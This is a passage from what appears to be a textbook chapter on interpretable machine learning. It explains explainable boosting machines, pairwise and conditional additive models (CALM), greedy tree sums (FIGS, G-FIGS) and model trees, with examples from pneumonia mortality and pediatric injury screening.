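Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth by construction. The explainable boosting machine builds them from small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the version in Microsoft's open-source package of that name. For a numerical outcome, the training goes roughly like this:

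1. Set the baseline to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take one feature. Work out the residual for each case, which is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't yet predict, and fit a very shallow tree to the residuals. The tree may split only on that feature.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add it to the feature's curve.
4. Move to the next feature, update the residuals and repeat, cycling through all the features thousands of times.

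The result contains thousands of trees, like a black-box ensemble, but every tree for age depends only on age. Together, the age trees form a single step-shaped curve, which the software stores as a table with one value per age band. To make a prediction, the software looks up one value for each feature and adds them.

When features overlap, the low learning rate spreads their shared effect across their curves. Suppose two blood tests carry identical information. At a rate of 1%, the first test's curve absorbs 1% of their joint effect, the second absorbs 1% of the remaining 99%, and so on. By the end, the first has 50.3% of the effect and the second 49.7%. At a rate of 100%, the first would take all of it. With the effect shared, the order of the features hardly matters, but each curve shows only about half of what the two tests jointly contribute. Chang and colleagues trained their dense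 models this way.

The algorithm finishes the single-feature curves before it chooses pairs. It then estimates how much each possible pair would reduce the remaining error and adds the top few. Cross-validation, which tests the model on held-out parts of the training data, can determine how many to add. Because the algorithm scores both features of a pair together, it can detect an exclusive-or that a greedy tree would miss, but it can't detect a pattern that appears only when three features are combined.

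A bump in a curve may be noise. The usual check takes a lot of computation, because it retrains the model on many random resamples of the data and draws error bars from the spread. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the training to keep a running average of the trees instead of their sum. They prove that each curve's error then approaches a bell-shaped distribution, which lets them calculate a confidence interval for each curve without resampling. The proof assumes that the true relationship is additive and that its curves have no sudden jumps. Under those assumptions, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter however many features there are. Without additivity, the error falls more slowly with each added feature.

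Some variants restrict the curves further. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) allows at most two thresholds per numerical feature in classification tasks, such as "bilirubin of 5.94 mg/dL or more". On six datasets, its AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that of a boosting machine without feature pairs.

### A prediction from three curves

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model with pairwise terms on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. The 46 features came from patient histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The algorithm kept 10 of the 1,035 possible feature pairs, so the model has 56 terms.

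Three of its curves are enough to show the arithmetic. The values below are rounded, and the example assumes the other terms contribute zero.

| Term | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Very low diastolic blood pressure | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total (log odds) | +0.15 | −0.47 |
| Risk of death, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) | 54% | 38% |

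The terms add up in log odds, so the same term changes the probability by different amounts for different patients. One extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That raises the probability from 10% to 23% for a patient at the baseline, and from 54% to 76% for the 86-year-old.

The curves can also show detail that a linear model or a smooth spline would miss. The risk from age is flat until 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, through changes in activity or health insurance, but they can't rule out chance or the influence of other features.

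### The asthma effect

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule-learning method in the same project produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would deny them the care that had lowered their risk.

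The project team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds, although it was less accurate.

Two decades later, the additive model learned the same effect, and its plot for asthma showed it. An analyst can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it leaves the average score unchanged, because the algorithm gives every term a mean of zero over the training data. The unedited model had a test AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so readability did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

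Asthma is a weak test of whether people can find such problems by reading curves, since Caruana and colleagues already knew about it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are better tests, because the original project hadn't noticed that they also appear to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they haven't confirmed it. The heart rate curve led them to missing data. It was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and they found no values in that range in the data. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

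Deleting a term only partly repairs the model. Features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, may carry part of the same pattern in their own curves. Because the records mostly describe asthmatics who received intensive care, the data also can't show how high the risk for asthmatics should be, and a doctor would have to supply that number.

Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on how the model is used. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, an insurer that uses predicted deaths to set prices and reserves would do better to keep the term because it makes the predictions more accurate.

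Caruana and colleagues also trained a much larger model, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That is too many plots to read, but a doctor can sort the terms by how much they add for one patient. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms count earlier hospital stays over the patient's whole history and over the past 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they add about 1.1 points, which triples the odds. Someone who looked at only one of these terms would underestimate how much the patient's history matters.

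### What a sum of curves cannot express

Replacing straight lines with curves does not help with exclusive-or, the earlier example in which each drug's effect depends on the other drug, because a yes/no feature has only two values and a line can pass through any two points. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive model gives everyone a risk of 50%.

Real data contain milder versions of this problem. In a dataset of 17,379 hourly bicycle rental counts, rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A plain boosting machine has to average the two patterns into one curve. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that its root mean squared error is 100 rentals, which falls to 55 with pairwise terms.

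Sometimes a change of scale removes an interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an outcome equal to $x_1 x_2$. The effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, so adding two curves can't represent the outcome. But its logarithm is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, which two curves represent exactly. No increasing change of scale can remove the interaction in exclusive-or, because the direction of each input's effect depends on the other input.

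### Why pairwise terms are harder to read

Pairwise terms can represent exclusive-or, because a heatmap can give each of the four combinations its own value. The cost is that no single plot then shows what a feature does. If feature $i$ changes from $a$ to $b$, the score changes by

$$f_i(b) - f_i(a) + \sum_{j} \big[ f_{ij}(b, x_j) - f_{ij}(a, x_j) \big]$$

where the sum runs over every feature paired with $i$. In the bicycle model, the hour of day has one curve and seven heatmaps. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers the prediction by somewhere between 257 and 430 rentals for most cases, depending on the weather, the season and so on. To find the figure for a particular day, a reader has to look up two cells in each of seven heatmaps.

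A second problem is that different combinations of curves and heatmaps can give the same predictions. Suppose a patient is at high risk (1) when taking two drugs together and at low risk (0) otherwise. All three versions below give exactly these predictions. In each version, both drugs have the same curve, so the table shows it once.

| Version | Baseline | Each drug, if taken | Each drug, if not taken | Pair term: neither | Pair term: one only | Pair term: both |
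|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

A reader of version A would conclude that neither drug does anything alone but the combination is dangerous. A reader of version B would conclude that each drug is dangerous and the combination is safer than their separate effects suggest. Since the two models are the same function, the plots mean little until a rule fixes how to divide the effect between the individual drugs and their interaction.

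Lengerich and colleagues use a rule from functional ANOVA that puts as much as possible into the single-feature curves. The pair term keeps only what no sum of curves could express, so every row and column of its heatmap must average zero. Their algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the matching point on one feature's curve, then does the same with the columns and the other feature's curve. It repeats both steps until nothing is left to move, then moves each curve's average into the baseline. This turns both A and B into C, whose pair term has the pattern of exclusive-or.

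The averages depend on how common each combination is, so the split does too. Version C assumes that all four combinations are equally common, and taking a drug raises its own term by 0.5, from −0.25 to +0.25. If only 10% of patients take each drug, independently of the other, the term rises by only 0.1, from −0.01 to +0.09. The drug matters less on average because few patients take the other one, but the model's predictions are the same. Anyone who publishes a curve therefore needs to state the population it was averaged over.

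These corrections can be large. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two levels of splits on California house prices. Before correction, the heatmap of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The algorithm moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude into their own curves, and the error disappeared. Explainable boosting machines need less correction because they fit the curves first, but correction still noticeably changed the curve for one blood test in intensive care data.

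The same correction makes some apparent black boxes readable. A tree with two levels of splits uses at most two features on any path, so a sum of hundreds of such trees is an additive model whose terms each use one or two features. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes how to regroup the leaves of a tree ensemble by the features they use, apply the zero-average rule, and draw the result as line plots and heatmaps.

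### Several curves per feature: how CALM works

CALM, short for conditionally additive local models, represents interactions without heatmaps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* introduced it in 2026. Each feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j^{(r_j)}(x_j)$$

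Here $r_j$ is the region that the case falls into for feature $j$. In the simplest bicycle model, the hour of day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Temperature also has two curves, one for the hours up to 6 am and one for later hours. Humidity barely interacts with the other features, so it keeps a single curve.

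CALM can represent the exclusive-or of two drugs exactly. It uses a rising curve for the first drug in patients who don't take the second, and a falling curve in those who do.

Training has three steps:

1. **Train a black box.** The default is XGBoost, a popular algorithm for boosted trees. CALM uses it only to find interactions.
2. **Find the regions.** For each case in the data, the algorithm varies one feature, such as the hour, holds everything else fixed and records the black box's predictions. This gives one line per case. If all the lines have the same shape, the feature doesn't interact with others. If they differ, the algorithm looks for a condition that sorts them into more uniform groups, and it accepts a split only if it reduces their spread by more than 5%. By default, a feature's tree of conditions has at most two levels. The algorithm then adds these trees to the model one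 at a time, and stops when the best remaining one would explain less than one extra percentage point of the variation in the black box's predictions.
3. **Fit the curves.** A boosting procedure fits all the curves together to the real outcomes, using for each curve only the cases in its region.

Step 2 ends with a selection because the same interaction shows up twice. If the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, the reverse is also true, so both features get a candidate tree, although one is enough.

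A few curves can combine into many different models. With ten features and two curves each, there are 20 curves to read and up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 additive models, each for a different kind of case. With four curves per feature, the most that a two-level tree allows, there are 40 curves and up to 1,048,576 models. Some combinations may be impossible, for instance when two features use the same condition. Fitting the models separately would leave most of them with almost no data. CALM avoids this because each curve is shared by many models, so a feature with four equal regions still has a quarter of the data for each curve. If all the features shared one two-level tree, there could be only four additive models.

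A single plot doesn't always show a feature's full effect, however. In the bicycle model, moving from 6 am to 7 am changes the hour's own contribution and also switches which curves apply for temperature and year. CALM marks such points on the hour's plot with a dotted line. The switch at 7 am adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other features, so the plot shows that the effect is positive but not its exact size. Between dotted lines, the plot shows the exact change in the prediction. For example, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. In a small study, readers answered more questions correctly with these curves than with heatmaps.

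### What CALM gains and loses in accuracy

On the bicycle data, CALM recovers most of what pairwise terms add:

| Model | Root mean squared error (rentals) |
|---|---|
| Boosting machine, no pairs | 100.2 |
| CALM | 62.4 |
| Boosting machine with pairs | 54.8 |
| XGBoost | 39.4 |

CALM reduces the error by 37.8 and the pairwise model reduces it by 45.3, so CALM closes 83% of the gap to the pairwise model. It closes 62% of the gap to XGBoost.

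*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests CALM on 24 datasets and counts a difference only if it exceeds the variation between test folds. By that standard, CALM was better than the boosting machine without pairwise interactions on 11 datasets and level with it on 13. Against the boosting machine with pairwise interactions, CALM was better on one, level on 12 and worse on 11. On the datasets where XGBoost beat the plain additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap between them in regression and 31% in classification.

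Three artificial datasets help explain the mixed record. In one, the shape of a feature's curve changes abruptly with the signs of two others. CALM reached an R² of 0.990, while the pairwise model reached only 0.711 because it has no three-way terms. In another, the outcome includes the product of functions of two different features. The pairwise model represents this product directly and scored 0.972, while CALM had to approximate it with four curves and scored 0.958. So CALM suits abrupt interactions, while pairwise heatmaps suit gradual ones. On data from a power plant, CALM found no split worth keeping and remained a plain additive model, even though pairwise terms reduced the error.

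CALM also can't find an interaction that its black box missed. XGBoost chooses its splits greedily, so it and CALM might both miss a pure exclusive-or among many irrelevant features.

On average, CALM adds about eight curves to a plain additive model, while the boosting machine adds 14 or 15 heatmaps. Some CALM models add many more curves, such as one for household energy use that adds about 35. Allowing more conditions per curve improves accuracy but gives the reader more to read. In regression, CALM closes a median of 17% of the gap to XGBoost with one level of conditions, 37% with two and 49% with three, while the number of interactions roughly doubles with each added level.

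CALM's structure is fairly stable. When CALM was refitted on five overlapping samples of each dataset, all five versions matched on whether to split a feature for 77% of features, and on its full set of conditioning features for 71%. Learning about the world from a CALM still requires checking whether a particular split recurs.

### Choosing interactions with foundation models

Another way to improve additive models is to choose better interactions. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, choose them using a tabular foundation model, a large neural network already trained on a great many tables. They mainly use TabPFN, which was trained only on artificial tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it can predict the rest without further training.

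TabDistill gives the data to TabPFN, then hides different combinations of features and measures how the predictions change. If hiding two features together has a different effect from the sum of hiding each one alone, the features interact. TabDistill repeats this for each case and passes the most frequent interactions to an explainable boosting machine. The final model is an ordinary additive model with a few interaction terms, and it does not use TabPFN to make predictions.

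Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets. Seven were versions of TabDistill. The other two were FAST, which is the boosting machine's usual way of ranking pairs, and RuleFit, which takes rules from a random forest. They allowed between one and eight interactions and ranked the methods by the accuracy of the resulting boosting machine. The main version of TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 in regression and 3.1 in classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST and 5.2 and 4.3 for RuleFit. The choice of method mattered most when the model could include only a few interactions.

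Average ranks don't show how much accuracy improved. All the datasets were small, with fewer than 2,000 cases and ten features, so a boosting machine could often have included a large share of the possible pairs anyway. Part of TabDistill's advantage may come from being able to choose interactions among three features, which FAST doesn't evaluate. A three-way interaction doesn't fit on one heatmap, so a reader needs a separate heatmap for each value or range of the third feature.

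## Small sums of decision trees

Unlike a heatmap, a decision tree can represent interactions among any number of features, but it is an inefficient way to add separate effects. A tree sum adds the outputs of a few small trees. Each tree can represent an interaction, and unrelated effects can go in different trees.

### Why a single tree needs duplicate branches

Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, illustrate the inefficiency with a toy function:

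$$y = \mathbf{1}[X_1 > 0] + \mathbf{1}[X_2 > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[X_3 > 0]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For example, if the three conditions are being over 60, taking drug A and taking drug B, a patient gets one point for being over 60 and one point for taking both drugs.

Two small trees represent this function with three splits in total. One splits on age, and the other splits on drug A and then, among those who take it, on drug B. A single tree needs five splits. If it starts with age, it has to repeat both drug splits in each branch, which makes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If it starts with drug A, it still needs five, because it splits once on drug B and then on age in three places.

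The duplication gets worse quickly. If several trees use separate features, a single tree that represents their sum generally needs at least as many leaves as the product of their leaf counts:

$$\#\text{leaves}(f) \ge \prod_{k=1}^{K} \#\text{leaves}(f_k)$$

Five trees with four leaves each have 15 splits in total. A single tree for the same function needs 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 splits.

### What the duplication costs

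A tree's prediction at a leaf is the average outcome of the training cases there. If 10,240 patients are spread evenly across the leaves, each leaf of the single large tree gets 10 patients, while each leaf of the five small trees gets 2,560. An average over 10 patients is much noisier than one over 2,560. An irrelevant feature is also more likely to separate the outcomes by chance in a small group, so a deep tree, which splits many small groups, is more likely to contain useless splits.

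In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove that noise adds at least $L\sigma^2/2n$ to the expected squared error of a tree with $L$ leaves, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For the tree with 1,024 leaves, this lower bound is 5% of the noise variance. Using fewer leaves reduces this error but makes the tree a cruder approximation.

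When the true function is a sum of smooth curves, one for each of $s$ features, the error of a single decision tree cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$, even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. With ten features, eight times as much data lowers this limit by only 29%. Methods designed for sums can cut their error to a quarter with the same increase in data, as the explainable boosting machine does under its assumptions. The proof of the limit covers trees that use one part of the data to choose splits and another to set the leaf values. Most software does not build trees this way.

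This problem arises because each leaf's prediction uses only the cases in that leaf, even when cases in other leaves are informative about the same effect. Algorithms for optimal trees, such as GOSDT, don't solve it, because greedy search isn't the cause. One partial remedy is hierarchical shrinkage, which keeps the tree's splits but pulls each leaf's prediction towards the averages of the larger groups above it.

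*On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) proves that optimal single trees learn as fast as any method can, in the worst case, over a broad class of functions that behave differently in different regions. Because this guarantee concerns the worst case, single trees can still be slow on an easier kind of function within that class, such as a sum.

### How FIGS grows several trees at once

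Tan, Singh and colleagues introduced an algorithm called FIGS, short for fast interpretable greedy-tree sums. It modifies CART so that it can start new trees as it goes:

1. Start with no trees and set a cap on the total number of splits.
2. Calculate each case's residual under the current trees.
3. Find the best split of every leaf in every existing tree, and the best first split for a new tree. Measure each by how much it would reduce the squared residuals.
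4. Make only the best of these splits. The value of each new leaf is its parent's value plus the average residual of its cases. A new tree starts from a value of zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the number of splits reaches the cap.

We can see how this works on the toy function with eight patients, one for each combination of age group, drug A and drug B. The table shows how much the best split at each place would reduce the sum of squared residuals.

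| Place for the next split | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tree | **2.0** | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Age tree, 60 or under | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Age tree, over 60 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Drug tree, not taking drug A | – | – | 0 |
| Drug tree, taking drug A | – | – | **1.0** |

In round 1, splitting on age reduces the sum of squared residuals by 2.0, compared with 0.5 for splitting on either drug. The age tree predicts 0.25 for patients aged 60 or under and 1.25 for the rest. The residuals are then 0.75 for the two patients who take both drugs and −0.25 for the other six.

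In round 2, CART would have to split one of the two age groups on a drug, for a gain of 0.25. FIGS can instead start a new tree with the same split, which doubles the gain because the new tree covers all eight patients. Drug A and drug B tie, and this example uses drug A. In round 3, the best split is on drug B among patients who take drug A.

After three rounds, the drug tree adds 0.75 to the score of patients who take both drugs and subtracts 0.25 from everyone else's. A patient over 60 who takes both drugs scores 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, which is exactly right, and the model is also exact for the other seven patients.

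The user can choose the cap by cross-validation or by how long a model readers can handle. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the number of splits, while CART's grows linearly, but the difference matters little for models with 10 or 20 splits.

### Random forests, boosting and RuleFit

Random forests and boosted trees are also sums of trees, but they don't separate effects in this way. A random forest grows each tree independently to predict the whole outcome, so every tree has to duplicate branches. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the residuals of the earlier ones, but it finishes one tree before starting the next, whereas FIGS can add a split to any tree in any round. On the toy function, if boosting used two levels of splits, its first tree would split on age and then on a drug in both age groups, mixing the two effects.

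RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, takes a different approach. It first grows an ensemble of trees of various sizes. Every node below the top of a tree becomes a rule, which holds for a case that meets all the conditions on the path to that node. A tree with $t$ leaves yields $2(t-1)$ rules, so 500 trees with an average of four leaves yield 3,000. RuleFit then fits a linear model with the rules as its features, and an L1 penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero:

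$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k\, r_k(x)$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is 1 if rule $k$ holds for the case and 0 if it doesn't. RuleFit can represent the toy function with two rules, "over 60" and "takes drug A and drug B", each with a coefficient of 1. But it can only select rules that appeared in the original trees, and the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients of the selected rules.

The penalty is also heavier for rules that cover few cases. Friedman and Popescu deliberately leave the rules unscaled, so a rule that covers 1% of patients needs a coefficient about five times as large as one that covers half of them to make the predictions vary by the same amount. This guards against flukes but has the drawback for rare groups described earlier.

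*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) tested a newer implementation of RuleFit on four datasets. It was about as accurate as random forests while using fewer features, and was more accurate and sparser than the original RuleFit. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) replaces the L1 penalty with an exact search that chooses nodes from an ensemble and stops once its selection is provably optimal.

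### What the theory guarantees

Tan, Singh and colleagues prove that FIGS can separate unrelated effects, a property they call disentanglement. If the features fall into statistically independent blocks, and the outcome is a sum of functions that each use one block, then with unlimited data each tree that FIGS grows uses features from only one block. In the toy function, age is one block and the two drugs are another.

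The proof generalizes round 2 of the example. If a leaf of the age tree contains a share π of all patients, splitting it on a drug reduces the error by only π times as much as making the same split at the top of a new tree. In the example, π was 1/2 and the reductions were 0.25 and 0.5. Starting a new tree is therefore always better than mixing blocks.

The guarantee assumes that the blocks are independent, so it does not apply if, for example, older patients take more drugs. FIGS may grow several trees for one block. Because it is greedy, it has the same difficulty as CART with a pure exclusive-or. Tan, Singh and colleagues caution that separate trees in a model are not evidence of separate causes.

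A second theorem bounds the error of a sum of trees. It assumes that the blocks are independent, the functions are smooth, the noise has constant variance, and someone who knows the true function chooses the shape of each tree. The error then shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/(d_{\max}+2)}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the number of features in the largest block. For a single tree, the corresponding exponent depends on the total number of features. When every block has one feature, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, which is the best possible for this problem. Because choosing the tree shapes requires knowing the true function, the theorem shows that a good tree sum exists but not that FIGS finds it.

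Tan, Singh and colleagues simulated data with 50 features from four functions: a linear function, a single eight-way interaction and two different sums of three-way interactions. FIGS and its ensemble version were the most accurate methods, or close to it, on all four. An additive model did best on the linear function but poorly on the interactions, while random forests and XGBoost handled the interactions but did poorly on the linear function.

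### Accuracy on benchmark datasets

Tan, Singh and colleagues compared FIGS with CART, RuleFit and boosted one-split trees on six classification and nine regression datasets, with between 200 and about 117,000 cases. They plotted test accuracy against the number of splits, counting each RuleFit rule as one split even if it had several conditions. When the models could have only a few splits, FIGS was the most accurate on average, and its lead was larger on the bigger datasets.

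On two of the datasets, FIGS with fewer than 15 splits had a higher AUC than a random forest of 100 trees. One dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom defaulted, and the other covers 6,172 criminal defendants, some of whom reoffended. These results are strong evidence that this forest's extra complexity was unnecessary, though a better-tuned ensemble might have done better. On a diabetes dataset of 768 people, FIGS did very well with fewer than 10 splits but began to overfit with more.

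An independent test in *RO-FIGS* (Matjašec, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) was less favourable. It compared 11 methods on 22 classification datasets by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative ones. The table shows some of the average ranks, where 11 would mean a method was the best on every dataset.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| RO-FIGS | 8.8 |
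| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 8.5 |
| Random forest | 6.1 |
| Model tree (linear models in its leaves) | 5.5 |
| Single decision tree | 5.3 |
| FIGS, at most 20 splits | 4.5 |
| Optimal tree, at most three levels | 3.4 |

FIGS ranked below an ordinary decision tree. Only FIGS was capped at 20 splits, and Matjašec and colleagues blame the cap for its poor showing. On Monk 2, the artificial benchmark with six attributes, FIGS scored 63.7% and the single tree 94.6%. Adding trees doesn't help much there because the effect of each attribute depends on all the others. FIGS makes good use of a small number of splits, but some datasets need more.

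Matjašec and colleagues' RO-FIGS modifies FIGS so that each split compares a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold. Training stops when further splits improve the model too little. RO-FIGS beat FIGS on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its lead over CatBoost was not statistically significant. The models averaged fewer than five trees, and on 15 datasets they had fewer than 15 splits.

The number of splits understates how complex these models are, however, because each split is harder to read. On the diabetes data, RO-FIGS produced one tree with one split, which tests a weighted sum of glucose, age and body mass index. It was more accurate than every other method, with a balanced accuracy of 73.6%. But a tree with one such split is a linear score with a cut-off, much like the risk scores described earlier.

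Gaining accuracy can also mean losing readability. Bagging-FIGS, which is as much a black box as a random forest or XGBoost, averages 100 FIGS models, each trained on a random resample of the data and restricted to a random subset of features in each round. With no cap on splits, its AUC was on average 0.013 higher than a random forest's and 0.015 higher than XGBoost's, with default settings.

### Screening injured children

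Emergency departments use short decision instruments to choose which patients to scan. Missing an injury can be fatal, while an unnecessary CT scan exposes a child to radiation. The first priority is therefore high sensitivity (the share of injured patients the instrument flags), followed by the highest possible specificity (the share of uninjured patients it clears).

Children under two often need different rules because they can't describe pain or memory loss. Training a separate model for each age group wastes data, since many signs of injury are the same at any age. Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*, propose a compromise called G-FIGS:

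1. Train a classifier to estimate, from every feature except age, the probability that a child belongs to each age group.
2. For each group, run FIGS on all the children, but weight each child by the probability of belonging to that group.

A three-year-old whose record looks like a toddler's therefore strongly influences the model for toddlers. For a new patient, the doctor uses only the model for that patient's age group.

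Nasseri and colleagues tested G-FIGS on records of 42,428 children with possible brain injury (of whom 0.9% had the injury), 3,313 with possible neck injury (16.3%) and 12,044 with possible abdominal injury (1.7%). Each model could have at most 16 splits, and where there were separate models for two age groups, the limit applied to each. This limit is realistic, since 93% of 643 popular instruments on the medical website MDCalc are no larger. The table shows average specificity on test data at sensitivities of at least 92% and at least 98%.

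| Method | Brain injury | Neck injury | Abdominal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, one model | 20.9% / 2.1% | 38.6% / 1.1% | 11.8% / 1.4% |
| CART, one per age group | 26.6% / 2.4% | 32.1% / 2.5% | 11.0% / 0.0% |
| FIGS, one model | 23.8% / 0.4% | 39.1% / 16.7% | 32.1% / 0.0% |
| FIGS, one per age group | 39.9% / 2.6% | 38.7% / 3.9% | 18.8% / 0.9% |
| G-FIGS | 42.0% / 6.4% | 42.2% / 15.7% | 29.7% / 3.0% |

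Of 10,000 children like those in the brain injury data, about 89 have the injury. At 92% sensitivity, G-FIGS misses about seven of them and correctly rules out the injury in about 4,160 others, compared with about 2,070 for a single CART tree. At 98% sensitivity, G-FIGS misses about two injured children but rules out the injury in only about 630 uninjured ones, so it would prevent few scans.

The estimates are noisy because so few children were injured. For brain injury at 92% sensitivity, the standard errors are between six and nine percentage points, so the 21-point lead of G-FIGS over a single CART tree is fairly convincing, but its two-point lead over separate FIGS models is not. G-FIGS does better mainly at the high sensitivities that matter for screening. CART with the same weighting had a higher AUC than G-FIGS on all three datasets, including 0.758 against 0.696 for brain injury.

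The neck injury model for children under two has three trees, which roughly cover signs and symptoms, how the injury happened, and its overall severity. A doctor can examine each tree separately, but its values are not risks on their own, because each tree corrects the others. For example, the second tree lowers the risk for children who arrived by ambulance. This looks medically wrong, but on the training data the tree raised specificity by 8.7 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 0.4 points. As with the asthma effect, doctors can see the pattern and decide whether to trust it.

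To test stability, Tan, Singh and colleagues changed the recorded outcome for some children in the neck injury data and retrained the models. With 5% of outcomes changed, the original and retrained models for the younger group had 93% of their combined features in common. For the older group, they had 64% in common. The 2025 journal version of *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* has the same main findings. The models would still need testing at other hospitals before doctors could rely on them.

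### Adding models or choosing between them

A tree sum uses all of its trees for every case, whereas a model tree sends each case to one leaf, which contains a small, usually linear model instead of a fixed prediction. Lenders use a similar design when they give each segment of borrowers its own scorecard. Neural mixtures of experts use a network to choose which parts of a larger model handle each case.

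A model tree can represent the toy function with a single split, on drug A. Patients who don't take drug A get a point if they are over 60. Those who do get one point for being over 60 and another for taking drug B. This takes one split instead of three, but the effect of age appears in both leaves, and the model has to estimate it separately from each leaf's patients. Adding interactions makes this duplication worse. Suppose there are five pairs of drugs, and taking both drugs in a pair adds one point. A tree sum needs five trees with two splits each, or 10 in total. A model tree has to split on at least one drug from every pair before the remaining effects are linear, so it needs at least 2⁵ = 32 leaves, each with its own linear model.

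Model trees do better than tree sums when many effects change together. If ten features each have different effects in infants and older children, a model tree needs one split and two linear models, while a tree sum has to repeat that split in each feature's tree. Model trees also suit gradual effects, since a line can follow a steady rise in risk that an ordinary tree has to approximate with steps. G-FIGS combines the two designs by using a separate sum of trees for each age group.

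In *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*, Roselli and Frank (2025) used an exact solver to choose all the splits and linear models together. At the same maximum depth, the resulting trees could predict better than optimal trees with fixed values in their leaves. They were about as accurate as trees from other algorithms, and consistently smaller. But the search was slow, and in some runs the solver reached its time limit before proving its best tree optimal. Roselli and Frank also point out that a small tree may be hard to read if its leaves contain long formulas. For example, a tree with four leaves and 30 features in each has 120 coefficients. *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators*, a 2019 paper, also found that linear models in the leaves make trees much shallower without making them less accurate.

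Some methods reduce the duplication by sharing information between leaves. In *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023), a prediction is the sum of the linear models along the path from the top of the tree to a leaf. The top model can use all the data to estimate effects that are the same for everyone, so the lower models only need to add local corrections. *Weighted Sum-of-Trees Model for Clustered Data* (2026) trains one tree for each known group, such as each type of sarcoma, and averages their predictions, weighted by how likely a new case is to belong to each group. On real data it was more accurate than a random forest with the same number of trees. It did best when there were more cases per group than groups, because each tree learns only from its own group. G-FIGS avoids that restriction by training every group's model on all the cases.

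## When a small ensemble can still be explained

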